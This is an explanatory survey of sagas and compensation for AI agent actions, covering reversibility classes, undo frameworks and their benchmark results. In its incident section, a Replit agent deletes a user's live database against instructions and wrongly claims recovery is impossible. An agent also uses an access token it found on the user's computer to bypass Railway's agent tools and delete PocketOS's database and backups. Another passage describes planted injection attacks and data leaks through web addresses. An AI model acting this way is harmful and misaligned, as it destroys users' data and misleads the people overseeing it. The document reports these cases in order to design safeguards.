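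Two sagas can also interfere with each other. *Managing data consistency in a microservice architecture using Sagas* (Richardson, 2019) gives the example of an online shop that creates an order, reserves the customer's credit and then approves the order. Suppose the customer cancels just after the shop creates the order. The cancellation changes the order's status to "cancelled", but the first saga is still running, so it reserves the credit and changes the status to "approved". The shop then delivers the cancelled order, even though every step worked as intended.

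The usual countermeasure is to mark the order as "pending" until the saga is complete. The cancellation program accepts only approved orders, so a customer who tries to cancel a pending one gets a message to try again later. Engineers call this a semantic lock because the application enforces it rather than the database.

A semantic lock brings back some of the waiting that sagas were meant to remove. In an earlier talk, *ACID Is So Yesterday*, Richardson (2017) called the refusal a "questionable user experience". He considered letting the cancellation wait for the first saga to finish, but thought this looked suspiciously like a distributed lock. The mark can also serve as a warning without blocking anyone. For instance, a bank can show a deposit as pending so that the customer knows not to count on it yet.

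Money can also seem to disappear partway through a saga. Garcia-Molina and Salem describe a saga that withdraws money from one account in T1 and pays it into another in T3, keeping the amount only in the program's memory in between. An auditor who adds up the accounts during T2 will find money missing. They solve this by recording the amount in the database as funds in transit. The auditor's program must include that record in its total, so they advise planning for such records when designing the database.

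Microsoft and Frank describe several other countermeasures, which a travel business could use as follows:

| Countermeasure | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Commutative updates | Overlapping sagas add and subtract seats and never overwrite the total |
| Pessimistic view | A saga that takes seats does so before its pivot, and one that frees seats does so after its pivot, so nobody buys a seat that a compensation then takes back |
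| Rereading | Just before paying, the agency checks that the fare is still $400, and starts again if it has changed |
| Version file | The hotel stores every change with its time, so an old change of address that arrives late does not replace a newer one |
| Choosing by risk | The companies use sagas for cheap bookings and a shared transaction for expensive ones, if they are willing to share one |

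Some businesses accept part of the risk. Frank describes how Den Danske Bank, then the largest bank in Denmark, ran two computer centres in different cities. Each centre accepted withdrawals on its own and then sent them to the other. If a customer withdrew money through both centres at almost the same moment, each could approve its withdrawal even though the account could not cover both. The bank judged this tolerable because the updates normally arrived soon and customers had to give their branch at least a day's notice before withdrawing a large sum.

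## Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

The programmer of a saga knows every step in advance and can decide which ones need a compensation and which one should be the pivot, but an AI agent chooses its steps as it works, from tools that other people wrote. Someone therefore has to tell the agent, or the software that supervises it, which actions it can undo. Researchers do this with reversibility classes, labels that record whether an action can be reversed exactly, only compensated for, or neither.

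### Three schemes and a sent email

*Revisable by Design* sorts actions into four classes:

- **Idempotent** actions, such as reading a file, change nothing in the world.
- **Reversible** actions have an exact inverse, as deleting a new file is the inverse of creating it.
- **Compensable** actions have no exact inverse, but a further action can bring about a state that the user accepts. An example is cancelling a ticket for a fee.
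- **Irreversible** actions have no compensation, or only one that costs too much. Deleting the only copy of some data belongs here.

The first name is confusing because engineers normally call an action idempotent if running it twice has the same effect as running it once. Deleting a file meets that definition, but it is not harmless.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agent actions into five levels of reversibility. R0 actions have no effect, R1 actions can be undone exactly by the agent, and R2 actions can be compensated for at a known and limited cost. R3 actions cause damage that takes a person, an outside process or an unknown amount of effort to repair, and R4 actions cause damage that nobody can repair. Under the suggested policy, an agent may take an R1 action and notify the user afterwards. It asks before an R2 action unless the user has approved a budget, asks before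 every R3 action, and never takes an R4 action on its own.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, score each action from 0 for irreversible to 1 for exactly reversible. Applied to the same five actions, the schemes mostly agree:

| Action | *Revisable by Design* | Waghmare and Sufi | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | Idempotent | R0 | No score needed |
| Edit a private file after saving a copy | Reversible | R1 | Close to 1 |
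| Book a ticket that the airline will cancel for a fee | Compensable | R2 | Between 0 and 1 |
| Email a client | Compensable | R4 | 0 |
| Delete the only copy of a file | Irreversible | R4 | 0 |

The two schemes classify the email differently. *Revisable by Design* counts it as compensable because the agent can send a correction, and the scheme's test is whether the user accepts the result. Waghmare and Sufi count it as irreversible because an outsider has received it, and a correction can't make the client forget it. A user may be satisfied with a correction that the client still resents, so choosing between the schemes partly means deciding whether to judge the correction by the user's view or the client's.

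*Revisable by Design* applies its classes to cases where a user changes the instructions halfway through a task. If the agent has already taken a compensable step that conflicts with the new instructions, it can't avoid having to compensate for that step, however well it plans. If the conflicting step was irreversible, the agent can't fully meet the new instructions. The paper proposes that the agent go back to just before the earliest conflicting step of either kind and keep all earlier work.

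The researchers tested the rule with the model DeepSeek-V3 and simulated tools, on tasks such as arranging a trip. A separate copy of the same model scored the results from 1 to 5. Following the rule scored 3.07, slightly below the 3.17 for undoing everything and starting again, but it discarded an average of 0.78 finished steps per run instead of 11.41. The rule scored 3.70 when all the agent's tools were idempotent or reversible, and about 3 when a quarter or more were not. When half or more were not, an agent that carried on under the new instructions without compensating for anything scored at least as well.

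The paper uses the share of an agent's tools that are idempotent or reversible as a measure of how hard a task will be to revise. This measure is rough because it counts the tools but not how often the agent uses them. An agent with one email tool among twenty might send no emails or fifty.

### Why one tool can belong to several classes

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist. Whoever is responsible for the action must already be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. No outside party must have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

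You can't tell from a tool's name whether an action is reversible, compensable or irreversible. If an agent deletes a file that it has backed up, it can restore the file. Without a backup, the same call destroys the file permanently. If only the IT department can open the backup, recovery depends on whether its staff have the time and are willing to help.

The details of the request matter as much. If an agent shares a salary spreadsheet with one colleague by mistake and withdraws access before the colleague opens it, nothing has leaked. If the agent instead shares it with the public, a stranger may have copied it within minutes, and withdrawing access doesn't delete the copy. The two calls may use the same tool and differ only in the argument that sets who can read the file.

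Waghmare and Sufi's classifier therefore initially assigns each tool the class of its broadest effect and lowers the class only for narrowly described arguments. A database command doesn't qualify for a lower class just because it begins with SELECT, the usual keyword for reading data, since it can also call a function that changes something. The classifier assigns R4 to any call it does not recognise.

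An operator can also lower an action's class by saving the earlier state first, which Waghmare and Sufi call prior-state capture. The operator declares what to save, how to restore it and how long to keep it. The classifier lowers the class only if it receives confirmation that the copy exists before the call goes ahead. Otherwise, it keeps the original class. A saved copy can never lower the class of a disclosure.

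Saved copies expire. Railway, a cloud hosting company, keeps daily database backups for 6 days, weekly ones for a month and monthly ones for three months. Suppose a customer uses all three, and an agent deletes a table. If somebody notices the next day, the customer can restore a backup made at most 24 hours before the deletion. After three weeks, the best remaining backup may be from a week before the deletion, and after two months, from a month before it. After four months, no backup from before the deletion remains.

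Restoring even a perfect copy gets riskier as other people continue working. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a text file and then a colleague changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved file erased the colleague's work too, just as writing back the count of 40 erased three airline bookings. Merging the versions removed only the agent's edit. When both had changed the same line, the merging software left the file unchanged for someone else to resolve.

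Another test used Git, a program that keeps successive versions of a project. The agent saved a version, and a contributor then saved a newer one. The undo command went back one version, so it removed the contributor's version from the top of the history and left the agent's in place. The contributor's file survived on disk.

### The hints that tools carry

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard that lets a tool's provider attach four yes-or-no hints. The hints indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes destroy something or only add to it, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with the outside world. If a tool has no hints, software should assume the riskiest answer for all four. Software most often uses the hints to decide when to ask the user for confirmation.

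None of the hints records whether anyone can undo the action. Sending an email need not count as destructive, because it only adds a message to a mailbox, but the sender can't take it back once the client has read it. Moving a file to the trash may count as destructive but is easy to reverse. The hints also describe the tool as a whole, so a file-sharing tool has the same hints whether an agent shares a file with one colleague or with everybody. The protocol's developers are still discussing whether software should work out some hints when a tool is called.

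A dishonest provider could also mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. The standard therefore requires software to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted provider. When developers were designing the hints, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how software could use a flag that couldn't be trusted.

To see how much the hints leave out, Waghmare and Sufi compared them with their own registry, which labels 536 tools on 20 servers. The registry has 333 tools in R0. Of the other 203, which do more than read, 115 are in R4 and only 49 are in R1 or R2. Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into the same levels, with read-only tools in R0, other tools that deal with the outside world in R4, and the rest in R1 or R3 depending on whether they are destructive. The two labels differed for 118 of the 481 tools with comparable hints.

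No combination of hints produces R2, so the hints cannot express compensation. If a system relied on them to decide when to ask for approval, it would let an agent freely use 20 tools that need approval according to the registry. It would also ask for approval for 41 tools that, according to the registry, do not need it.

The registry is not a reliable answer key, however. Waghmare and Sufi drafted it with the help of AI. Sufi then rated 148 tools from a sample of 150, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of these ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. The sample included all 31 tools that the registry had placed in R1, and Sufi's rating matched for only one of them. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it, which depend on where and how an agent uses the tool.

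### Replaying recorded runs through a gate

Waghmare and Sufi also checked when software using their classes would have stopped an agent to ask for approval. They used 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model from Anthropic, on two sets of test tasks. In 949 of these runs, the testers had planted an attacker's instructions in material the agent would read. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and Waghmare and Sufi could link 29 of those successes to a particular action.

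Their gate would have required approval for all 29 actions. A simpler rule, which requires approval for every action that writes and none that reads, would have required it for 18. In 1,209 runs without an attack, the gate would have required approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler rule.

All 11 extra catches depended on how the gate handles requests for web pages, not on the five classes. An agent that has read private data can leak it by putting it in the address of a page it requests. Once an agent has read any data, the gate therefore raises to R4 every call that could send data out, unless the operator has approved the destination. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web requests as ordinary reads, the gate caught 18 actions, the same number as the simpler rule. The replay is weaker evidence for the five classes than for the idea that an action's class depends on what the agent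 did earlier, since fetching a web page discloses little until the agent has a secret to put in the address.

The classes did not reduce interruptions either. The gate would have produced an average of about 1.5 requests per ordinary task. Prior-state capture would have removed only one of the 1,904 requests, because only one action in those runs was a file edit that qualified for it.

### Looking for a way back before acting

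POLAR does more than look up a label. Before an agent changes anything, the software tries to find a sequence of actions that would undo the change. To make this possible, an expert first writes down which tools in a given business reverse or compensate for which others. The software goes through the proposed calls from last to first, looks up an inverse for each, and checks any conditions against the current records. Kang and colleagues score each step as follows:

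- An exact inverse scores w, the expert's confidence in it, which is at most 1.
- An inverse that works only under some condition scores w if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't.
- A compensation scores w × (1 − loss), where the loss stands for what it fails to restore, such as a fee.
- An action that uses something up for good, or that has an effect outside the system, scores 0.

The sequence gets the score of its worst step. POLAR refuses the call if that score is below 0.80 or if it cannot find a complete sequence. Suppose an agent wants to change a flight, and the expert has set w at 0.95 and the loss at 0.10. The score is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, so the agent may go ahead. With a loss of 0.20, the score would be 0.76 and POLAR would refuse. Because only the worst step counts, ten changes with a loss of 0.10 each would also pass, even if reversing them meant paying ten fees.

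Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. POLAR raised the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. On the airline tasks, the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the two stronger ones lost 0.07 and 0.12. Five of the six models did worse with POLAR on the retail tasks, including gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, whose score fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

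One reason may be that a gate requiring a way to undo every action can stop an agent from correcting a mistake as well as from making one. POLAR blocked 150 attempts by gpt-oss-120B to return delivered goods, although customers may well have asked for those returns. It also often blocked cancellations of airline bookings. Both actions compensate for an earlier sale, but the expert's notes treated the returns as outside effects and gave no inverse for the cancellations.

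Rejecting changes may also explain the gains on the airline tasks. In a separate test with one of the weaker models, Kang and colleagues set POLAR to accept only exact inverses. The airline's tools have none, so POLAR rejected almost every change. The model's score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 when POLAR could use all its rules.

### Two deleted databases

An agent may be wrong about what it can undo. In July 2025, an agent on the software-building platform Replit deleted a live database belonging to a user, Jason Lemkin. He had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the agent had said a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database, but the rollback worked.

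Reports differ on how the data was recovered. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered it manually, while SFist (2025) reports that Replit confirmed restoring it from backup and blamed the agent's statement on "hallucination", a model's tendency to produce plausible falsehoods. In documentation quoted by The Stack, Replit had already explained that a rollback covers database changes and discards everything done since the checkpoint.

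The data could therefore be restored, though some later work might have been lost. If a user had believed the agent, they might have started rebuilding the database by hand and missed the chance to restore it. According to *Data recovery*, a page in Replit's current documentation, customers on one of its plans get seven days of history for a live database.

A better documented case followed in April 2026, when a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted PocketOS's live database and the backups stored with it. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

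Railway hosted the database, and Abdelwahab gives the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was trying to fix something unrelated and decided that a deletion would help. It found an access token on the user's computer that gave it control of the whole account, and used it to send a deletion request directly to Railway's servers. The request bypassed the tools Railway had built for agents, so no hint on those tools could have warned anyone.

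A user who made the same deletion on Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. A deletion request sent directly to the servers took effect at once and made the backups look unavailable. Railway kept further copies elsewhere in case of disaster, but PocketOS could not restore those itself. In Waghmare and Sufi's terms, the deletion was R1 through the dashboard and at least R3 by direct request.

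Even Railway seemed unsure at first whether the data could be recovered. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway's early messages to Crane suggested it could not. Railway then restored the data, apparently in full. On May 1, Railway (2026) announced that users now also had 48 hours to undo deletions requested directly from its servers. Any registry that correctly listed the request in April as having no undo was therefore out of date by May.

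## Compensation in AI agent frameworks

An AI agent chooses its steps as it works, so developers cannot write out and test its saga in advance. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) treats an agent's whole run on a task as one transaction. Recovering from a failed run means rolling back or compensating for its effects, which cannot be listed until the agent has acted.

An agent with 20 tools can make four calls in 160,000 sequences (20⁴), ignoring the arguments, so no programmer will write a recovery routine for each one. Twenty compensations, one per tool, could be enough if other software decides during the run which to use, in what order and with what arguments. Agent frameworks, which connect a model to its tools and run the agent's loop, can use this approach. The compensations can come from a developer, a language model, or a log of what the agent changed.

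Few systems get even this far. Of the 435 works that *Always-On Agents* covers, only 27 offer any kind of rollback.

### Compensations from the developer

The approach closest to a classical saga appears in Microsoft's *Tutorial 11 — Saga Orchestration*, part of the documentation for a toolkit that runs agents. The developer registers two web addresses for each step, one to carry it out and one to undo it. In the tutorial's example, one agent opens a request to add new code to a project, a second runs the tests, and a third tries to deploy the code to a trial server. The server is unreachable, so the toolkit cancels the test run and then closes the request.

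The saga's final status is "completed". The toolkit assigns that status when every step succeeds and also when every compensation succeeds, so anyone counting completed sagas would count this failure as a success.

If the developer registered no undo address for a step, the toolkit marks that step's compensation as failed, compensates for the other steps, and marks the saga "escalated", meaning a person has to resolve it. The tutorial repeats the usual advice to leave emails and notifications until last. That works when a developer arranges the steps, but an agent that chooses its own steps may send the email first.

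Even a well-tested compensation can fail because the agent isn't allowed to run it. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that a compensation is a separate operation with its own permissions. Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes a system that checks an agent's permission, task limits and budget before each request to an outside provider. These permissions can expire or cover a fixed number of uses, so an agent with permission for one booking could make it and then be unable to cancel it. *Always-On Agents* found no work that tests whether a system can undo a tool's effects after the agent's authority has lapsed.

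### Compensations from a language model

Developers have not written compensations for most of the tools an agent might use, but a language model can propose one on the spot, often from little more than the tool's name and description. *GOEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes GoEx, an early system built on this idea. The researchers wanted people to check an agent's results instead of its proposed actions, which is safe only if a person can undo the action or something limits the damage.

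For requests to web services, GoEx keeps a table of actions and the calls that reverse them. If an action isn't in the table, GoEx asks the model to write a reversing call, then records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues accept that this lets the model be "wrong at most once" for each new action, though that one mistake may still affect a real account. A reversal that worked before may also fail with different arguments. They give the example of Slack, a workplace chat service, where the call to delete what the agent sent may depend on how many messages there were.

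For databases, GoEx lets the user choose between two ways of undoing a change. It can hold the transaction open until the user has looked at the result, which guarantees an exact rollback but makes other users wait. Or it can commit the change immediately and rely on a reversing command from the model. GoEx first tries that command on a small stand-in database, which the model also generates.

Testing a reversal on a stand-in can miss mistakes. For example, if a command sets every fare to $100, the model might propose to reverse it by setting every fare to $80. The test succeeds if every fare in the stand-in was originally $80. But if the real fares were $80, $120 and $300, the reversal leaves two of them wrong.

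Some actions, such as sending an email, have no reversing call. For these, GoEx limits what the agent can reach, which Patil and colleagues call damage confinement. It searches the user's request for the name of a service and releases only the matching password or access key. A request to send a Slack message would give the agent access to Slack but not to the user's bank. This would not prevent or undo a message sent to the wrong colleague. Patil and colleagues published the design and code but no test results, so the paper does not show how often a model's reversing calls work.

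*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) keeps a record outside the model's context, because in long contexts models lose track of facts, such as a hotel booking that an agent may need to cancel. For each operation, it stores the inputs and outputs, the model's reasons, the compensation, and whatever the compensation needs before it can run.

SagaLLM's design example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne. The model first proposes itineraries, and the user picks one. SagaLLM then turns the itinerary into a saga of five bookings: the flight out, a hotel in Berlin, a train, a hotel in Cologne and the flight home. The compensation for each booking is to cancel it.

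SagaLLM also keeps a graph of the dependencies between operations. An entry (oᵢ, oⱼ, cᵢⱼ) means that oⱼ depends on oᵢ under condition cᵢⱼ. The Berlin hotel, for instance, depends on the outbound flight because the flight sets the date of arrival. If the flight booking fails, SagaLLM follows the graph to find the bookings that no longer make sense, cancels them, and replans only that part of the trip. A classical saga would cancel everything in reverse order.

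Separate checking agents look for errors such as an exceeded budget or an impossible connection. In the experiments, two of them used very short contexts so that they would not forget constraints themselves. A serious error triggers compensation, as a refused booking does.

In March 2025, Chang and Geng tested Claude 3.7, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and o1 on four planning problems from REALM-Bench, a benchmark they had created. In one problem, a family is cooking Thanksgiving dinner when one person's flight is delayed by three hours. Claude 3.7's new schedule left the turkey in the oven with nobody at home, allowed 30 minutes for a one-hour drive, and moved dinner past its deadline.

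In another problem, friends are driving to a wedding when an accident triples travel times near the airport. DeepSeek R1 told Pat to set off for the airport at 1:00, although Pat had already arrived there at 12:40. SagaLLM's log makes past actions unchangeable, and it applies the delay only to the rest of a journey:

new journey time = time already driven + 3 × normal time remaining

For someone 10 minutes into a 40-minute drive, this gives 10 + 3 × 30 = 100 minutes.

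Chang and Geng present four worked examples and give no success rates. The o1 model produced a workable wedding schedule by itself, though they considered it less precise than it could have been. More importantly, the examples involved no actual purchases. "Compensation" meant removing part of a schedule, so no hotel could charge a fee or refuse to cancel. The experiments support keeping a record outside the model and checking its plans, but they provide little evidence about compensating for a committed action.

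### Compensations from a log of changes

A framework that saves the old state before every change may not need specially written compensations. STRATUS (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a system that repairs faults in cloud services, works this way. It uses four separate agents to detect faults, diagnose them, make changes, and undo the changes if they don't help. The detection and diagnosis agents have read-only access.

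STRATUS records each change as a stack entry containing the command, the part of the system it affects, and the state to restore. To undo a repair, the undo agent takes entries off the top of the stack, so it reverses the latest change first. Chen and colleagues describe this agent as "arguably not intelligent", because it only works through the stack.

This is possible because Kubernetes, the underlying software, lets an engineer declare a desired state, such as three running copies of a program, and then adds or removes copies to match. To undo a change, STRATUS declares the old state again, which is closer to rollback than to compensation. If STRATUS cannot undo an action, it rejects the action or replaces it with one it can undo. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

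STRATUS decides whether to keep a repair by comparing the severity of the fault before and after:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × unhealthy machines

STRATUS lets the repairing agent run up to 20 commands, then compares the severity of the system's state with its severity at the start. If severity is no higher, STRATUS keeps the changes. Otherwise it undoes them all. The weights used to calculate severity are positive, and severity is infinite if the whole system is down.

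In one of the paper's examples, a fault starts at a severity of 15. The agent shuts down three copies of a program, updates it and restarts them. Severity rises to 22 while the program is off and then falls to 11, so STRATUS keeps the update. If the new version is faulty, severity rises to 24 and then 30, and STRATUS restores the old version, which returns severity to 15. A rule that stopped the agent as soon as severity rose would have blocked the good update as well as the faulty one.

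Chen and colleagues prove that severity never exceeds its starting level between repairs. Each repair either leaves severity the same or lower, or is undone, which returns the system to its previous state, so no sequence of repairs can end with higher severity than it began. The proof assumes that the undo is exact and that nobody else changes the system in the meantime. It also doesn't cover what happens during a repair, when severity can temporarily rise. A customer who tries to pay at that point may see the payment fail, and undoing the repair does not complete the purchase.

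STRATUS was tested on repair problems from two benchmarks that run simulated cloud services, with GPT-4o as the main model. On AIOpsLab it solved 9 of 13 problems, and the next-best agent solved 6. On ITBench it solved 9 of 18 (50%), compared with a 9.2% success rate for that benchmark's own agent. STRATUS was slower and more expensive than its rivals. On AIOpsLab it took an average of 812 seconds and cost $0.88 per problem, while the next-best agent took 223 seconds and cost $0.21.

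A further test on the AIOpsLab problems isolated the effect of undoing:

| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 |
| Further attempts, each starting from whatever the last one left behind | 3 |
| Further attempts, each starting after an undo | 9 |

The set has only 13 problems, but the difference between 3 and 9 is large. Failed repairs seem to leave the system in a state that makes the next repair harder. The result is some of the best evidence that undo improves an agent's work as well as limiting its damage.

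The ITBench result deserves less weight. In eight problems, STRATUS found that restarting the failing programs one by one made the fault disappear, because the benchmark's fault-injecting software no longer recognised the restarted programs. Restarting would not fix a wrong setting or a broken disk. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey that covers STRATUS, notes that the evidence for such methods comes mainly from code repositories and test environments.

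Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it is still difficult to exactly undo changes to data inside an application or interactions with outside systems. Declaring an old state works when the operator controls the software that restores it, but an operator has no such control over an airline's bookings.

### Four tool calls and a missing compensation

A framework that undoes actions in other companies' systems has to log each call and look for another call that counteracts it. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an add-on that does this for existing frameworks. RAC sits between the agent and its tools. It records each call as "pending" before sending it, then changes the entry to "completed" or "failed" and saves the result.

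Consider an agent that is organising a workshop on 14 May for 12 people. It books a room, raises the project's budget from $3,000 to $5,000, publishes a web page announcing the event, and tries to book a caterer who turns out to be busy. RAC's log would contain the first four columns of this table:

| Call | Arguments | Result | Status | Compensation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Book room | 14 May, 12 people | Booking R-204 | Completed | Cancel booking R-204 |
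| 2. Set budget | Workshop, $5,000 | "Updated" | Completed | Set the workshop budget to $3,000 |
| 3. Publish page | Title, text, date | Page P-51 | Completed | Nobody registered one |
| 4. Book caterer | 14 May, 12 people | "Unavailable" | Failed | None, as nothing was booked |

When the fourth call fails, RAC first checks whether the error is likely to be temporary. If so, it waits and tries again. Here the caterer is busy all day, so RAC uses a language model to check whether another tool could do the job. If that fails too, RAC compensates for all the completed calls in reverse order. It then adds a summary of these steps to the agent's context, so that the agent doesn't invite guests to a room it no longer has.

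Each compensation needs the right arguments. To cancel the room, RAC needs the booking number, which it can copy from the logged result. To restore the budget, it needs the old figure of $3,000, which is in neither the arguments nor the result of the call that changed the budget. If the agent looked up the budget earlier, a model can find the figure in the log of that lookup. Otherwise the model may have to guess. STRATUS avoids this problem by saving the old state with each change.

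The developer of an application can give RAC a list of compensations when setting up the agent. The developer of a tool can also name the tool that compensates for it in the tool's description, using an extra field that Perera and colleagues propose for the Model Context Protocol. For example, the description of a tool for booking flights would name the tool for cancelling them. If neither developer has supplied a compensation, RAC asks a language model to find one among the available tools.

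Nobody registered a compensation for publishing the page, and the frameworks would deal with this very differently:

| Framework | What happens to the workshop page |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's toolkit | The page stays up, the toolkit cancels the other steps, and a person is asked to step in |
| GoEx | The model writes a call to remove the page, unless the developer allows only actions with a known reversal |
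| STRATUS | Its rule would stop the agent from publishing the page in the first place |
| RAC | The model looks for a tool that removes pages. If it finds none, RAC assumes there is nothing to undo |

RAC's assumption is the most dangerous of these because no error alerts anyone that the page is still advertising a cancelled workshop. Perera and colleagues chose this behaviour because many harmless actions, such as printing text, also have no counterpart, and an error for each one would constantly interrupt normal work. They suggest asking the user or a model as possible improvements. A reversibility class would distinguish printing text to a screen, which needs no undoing, from publishing a page, which does.

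When a compensation exists but fails, RAC's published algorithm ends the rollback and produces an error report for the user. If resetting the budget failed, RAC would not go on to cancel the room, and the firm would still have to pay for it. Microsoft's toolkit would record the failure and cancel the room anyway.

### RAC's objection to SagaLLM

Perera and colleagues argue that SagaLLM relies too much on prompts. A model writes the code that carries out the plan, picks the compensation for each operation, and works out which inputs it needs. In the workshop example, a model could confuse cancelling a room with cancelling a whole event, or pass the page number instead of the booking number. They also object that SagaLLM plans the whole task in advance, so an unexpected failure forces it to plan again.

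However, RAC often relies on prompts too. In most of the experiments, Perera and colleagues had a model find both the compensations and their inputs. SagaLLM may even have an advantage, because it pairs each step with a compensation before the first booking, and a developer could read and test those pairs. When RAC has to query a model, it does so after something has gone wrong.

With RAC, the model doesn't have to remember which calls the agent made or in what order. It also doesn't have to decide when to start undoing them, because a fixed procedure does so once retries and alternatives have failed. RAC differs in these ways from an agent that has to reason its way out of a failure, no matter who wrote the compensations.

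The experiments compared RAC with SagaLLM, with an ordinary agent, and with the same agent plus a prompt explaining how to recover from failures. Most runs used Gemini 2.5 Flash. SagaLLM's published code did not work, and its developers did not reply to a request for help, so Perera and colleagues repaired the code. The SagaLLM results are for this repaired version.

The first set of tasks came from τ²-bench, the simulated customer-service benchmark on which Kang and colleagues tested POLAR. RAC and SagaLLM both succeeded in 97% to 100% of runs in each of the three businesses, while the ordinary agent did in 45% to 90%. A run also counted as a success if the agent declined the task and left no side effects. On the telecoms tasks, SagaLLM succeeded in 100% of runs but finished the task in only 2%. RAC finished the task in 99%, using 76% more tokens, the units of text for which model providers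 charge.

The ordinary agent succeeded in all 15 runs on five REALM-Bench problems without a recovery system, so these problems provide little evidence about the value of compensation. Because it plans ahead, SagaLLM used between 1.7 and 26 times as many tokens as RAC. RAC's score on the Thanksgiving problem is unclear because the paper gives it as 3 out of 3 in one table and 1 out of 3 in another.

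Perera and colleagues then added three problems with failures that the instructions don't mention. They ran each problem three times with Gemini 2.5 Flash and three times with GPT-5.4, a stronger model:

| Problem | Ordinary agent | With recovery prompt | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines break down briefly | 0 and 0 | 3 and 3 | 1 and 1 | 3 and 3 |
| Machines break down for good | 0 and 3 | 0 and 3 | 2 and 0 | 3 and 3 |
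| The third of three flight bookings fails | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 2 and 0 |

(Each cell gives the number of successes out of three, first with Gemini and then with GPT-5.4.)

RAC clearly did best on the two problems with machines, but the first only requires retrying, and a prompt was enough to solve it. On the second, GPT-5.4 did as well as RAC without any help. SagaLLM did worst when it had to replan. In an extra run without the usual limits, it used 10 rounds of planning and 5 million tokens before it stopped without succeeding.

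The flight problem is the most direct test of compensation, because the agent must cancel two successful bookings after the third fails. RAC did this in two of six runs and SagaLLM in one. Perera and colleagues suspect that hallucination explains why results fell with the stronger model, yet avoiding hallucination was a main reason for building RAC. On seven of the other problems, they also ran RAC with compensations supplied by a person, and it succeeded every time. They report no such run for the flight problem, where it would have shown whether the model's choice of compensation caused the failures.

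Kang and colleagues separately tested their own simplified version of SagaLLM's list of compensations on τ²-bench, alongside POLAR. It raised the average score in 7 of 18 combinations of model and business. On the airline tasks, the four weaker models gained between 0.03 and 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two stronger ones lost 0.03 and 0.09. On the retail tasks, five of the six models did worse. These results suggest that adding compensation can make a capable agent worse at completing its tasks. The scores measure how well an agent completed its task, so they can't be compared directly with RAC's success rates, and they don't show how much harm the compensations prevented.

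All of these experiments used simulated tools or plans that were never carried out. No agent had to cancel a booking with a real hotel, wait three days for a refund, or deal with a company that had changed its terms since the booking. The results support keeping the log and the order of recovery outside the model, but they don't show how reliably any framework can find a compensation that a real company will accept.

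### When several agents act at once

Suppose a second agent works on the same project as the workshop organiser. The first agent raises the budget from $3,000 to $5,000, and the second adds $1,000 for travel, bringing it to $6,000. The caterer then turns the first agent down. As with the airline's seat count, restoring the old figure of $3,000 would erase the second agent's change, while subtracting $2,000 gives the correct $4,000. The logged call was "set the budget to $5,000", so a model that looks for its opposite is likely to set the budget back to $3,000.

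STRATUS prevents such conflicts by letting only one agent make changes at a time. The undo agent needs the same lock as the repairing agent, so no other agent can make changes between a repair and its reversal. Chen and colleagues list this as a limitation, because STRATUS cannot handle agents that write at the same time. The lock applies only to STRATUS's own agents, so an engineer who adjusts a setting by hand during a repair could lose the adjustment when the undo agent restores the old state.

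Even calls from a single agent can arrive out of order. If an agent asks a bank to raise a card's limit and then immediately charges the card, the charge may arrive first and fail. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes a system that sends each outside call only after the previous one has finished, and compensates in reverse order if the task is abandoned. Four 30-second calls would then take two minutes, instead of the 30 seconds they would take if sent together. The system also controls only the order of calls within one transaction, and does not address what to do when a second agent has already relied on the first one's work.

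In an example from Perera and colleagues, one agent changes a customer's flight and hotel, and then a second agent charges a fee for the change. If the hotel change fails, RAC reverses the flight change and records this in the shared context, where the second agent can see that it shouldn't charge the fee. If both agents worked at the same time, the second might charge the fee before the hotel change failed. Somebody would then have to refund the fee, which would not appear in the first agent's own calls.

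SagaLLM's dependency graph could handle that case if it included both agents. It would show that the fee depends on the change of booking, so cancelling the change would lead to a refund. But the graph has to be complete. If an agent reads a date from a shared calendar and buys a train ticket for that date, the ticket depends on the calendar entry even if nobody records the dependency.

Permissions also become harder to manage when agents delegate work. A planning agent may hand a booking to a second agent, which may hand the payment to a third. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes that an agent at the end of such a chain may do only what every agent above it is also allowed to do, and only while those permissions last. This limits the damage a faulty agent can cause. But if one permission in the chain expires between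 a payment and its refund, the agent that made the payment can no longer reverse it, and the framework has to find another agent or a person who can.

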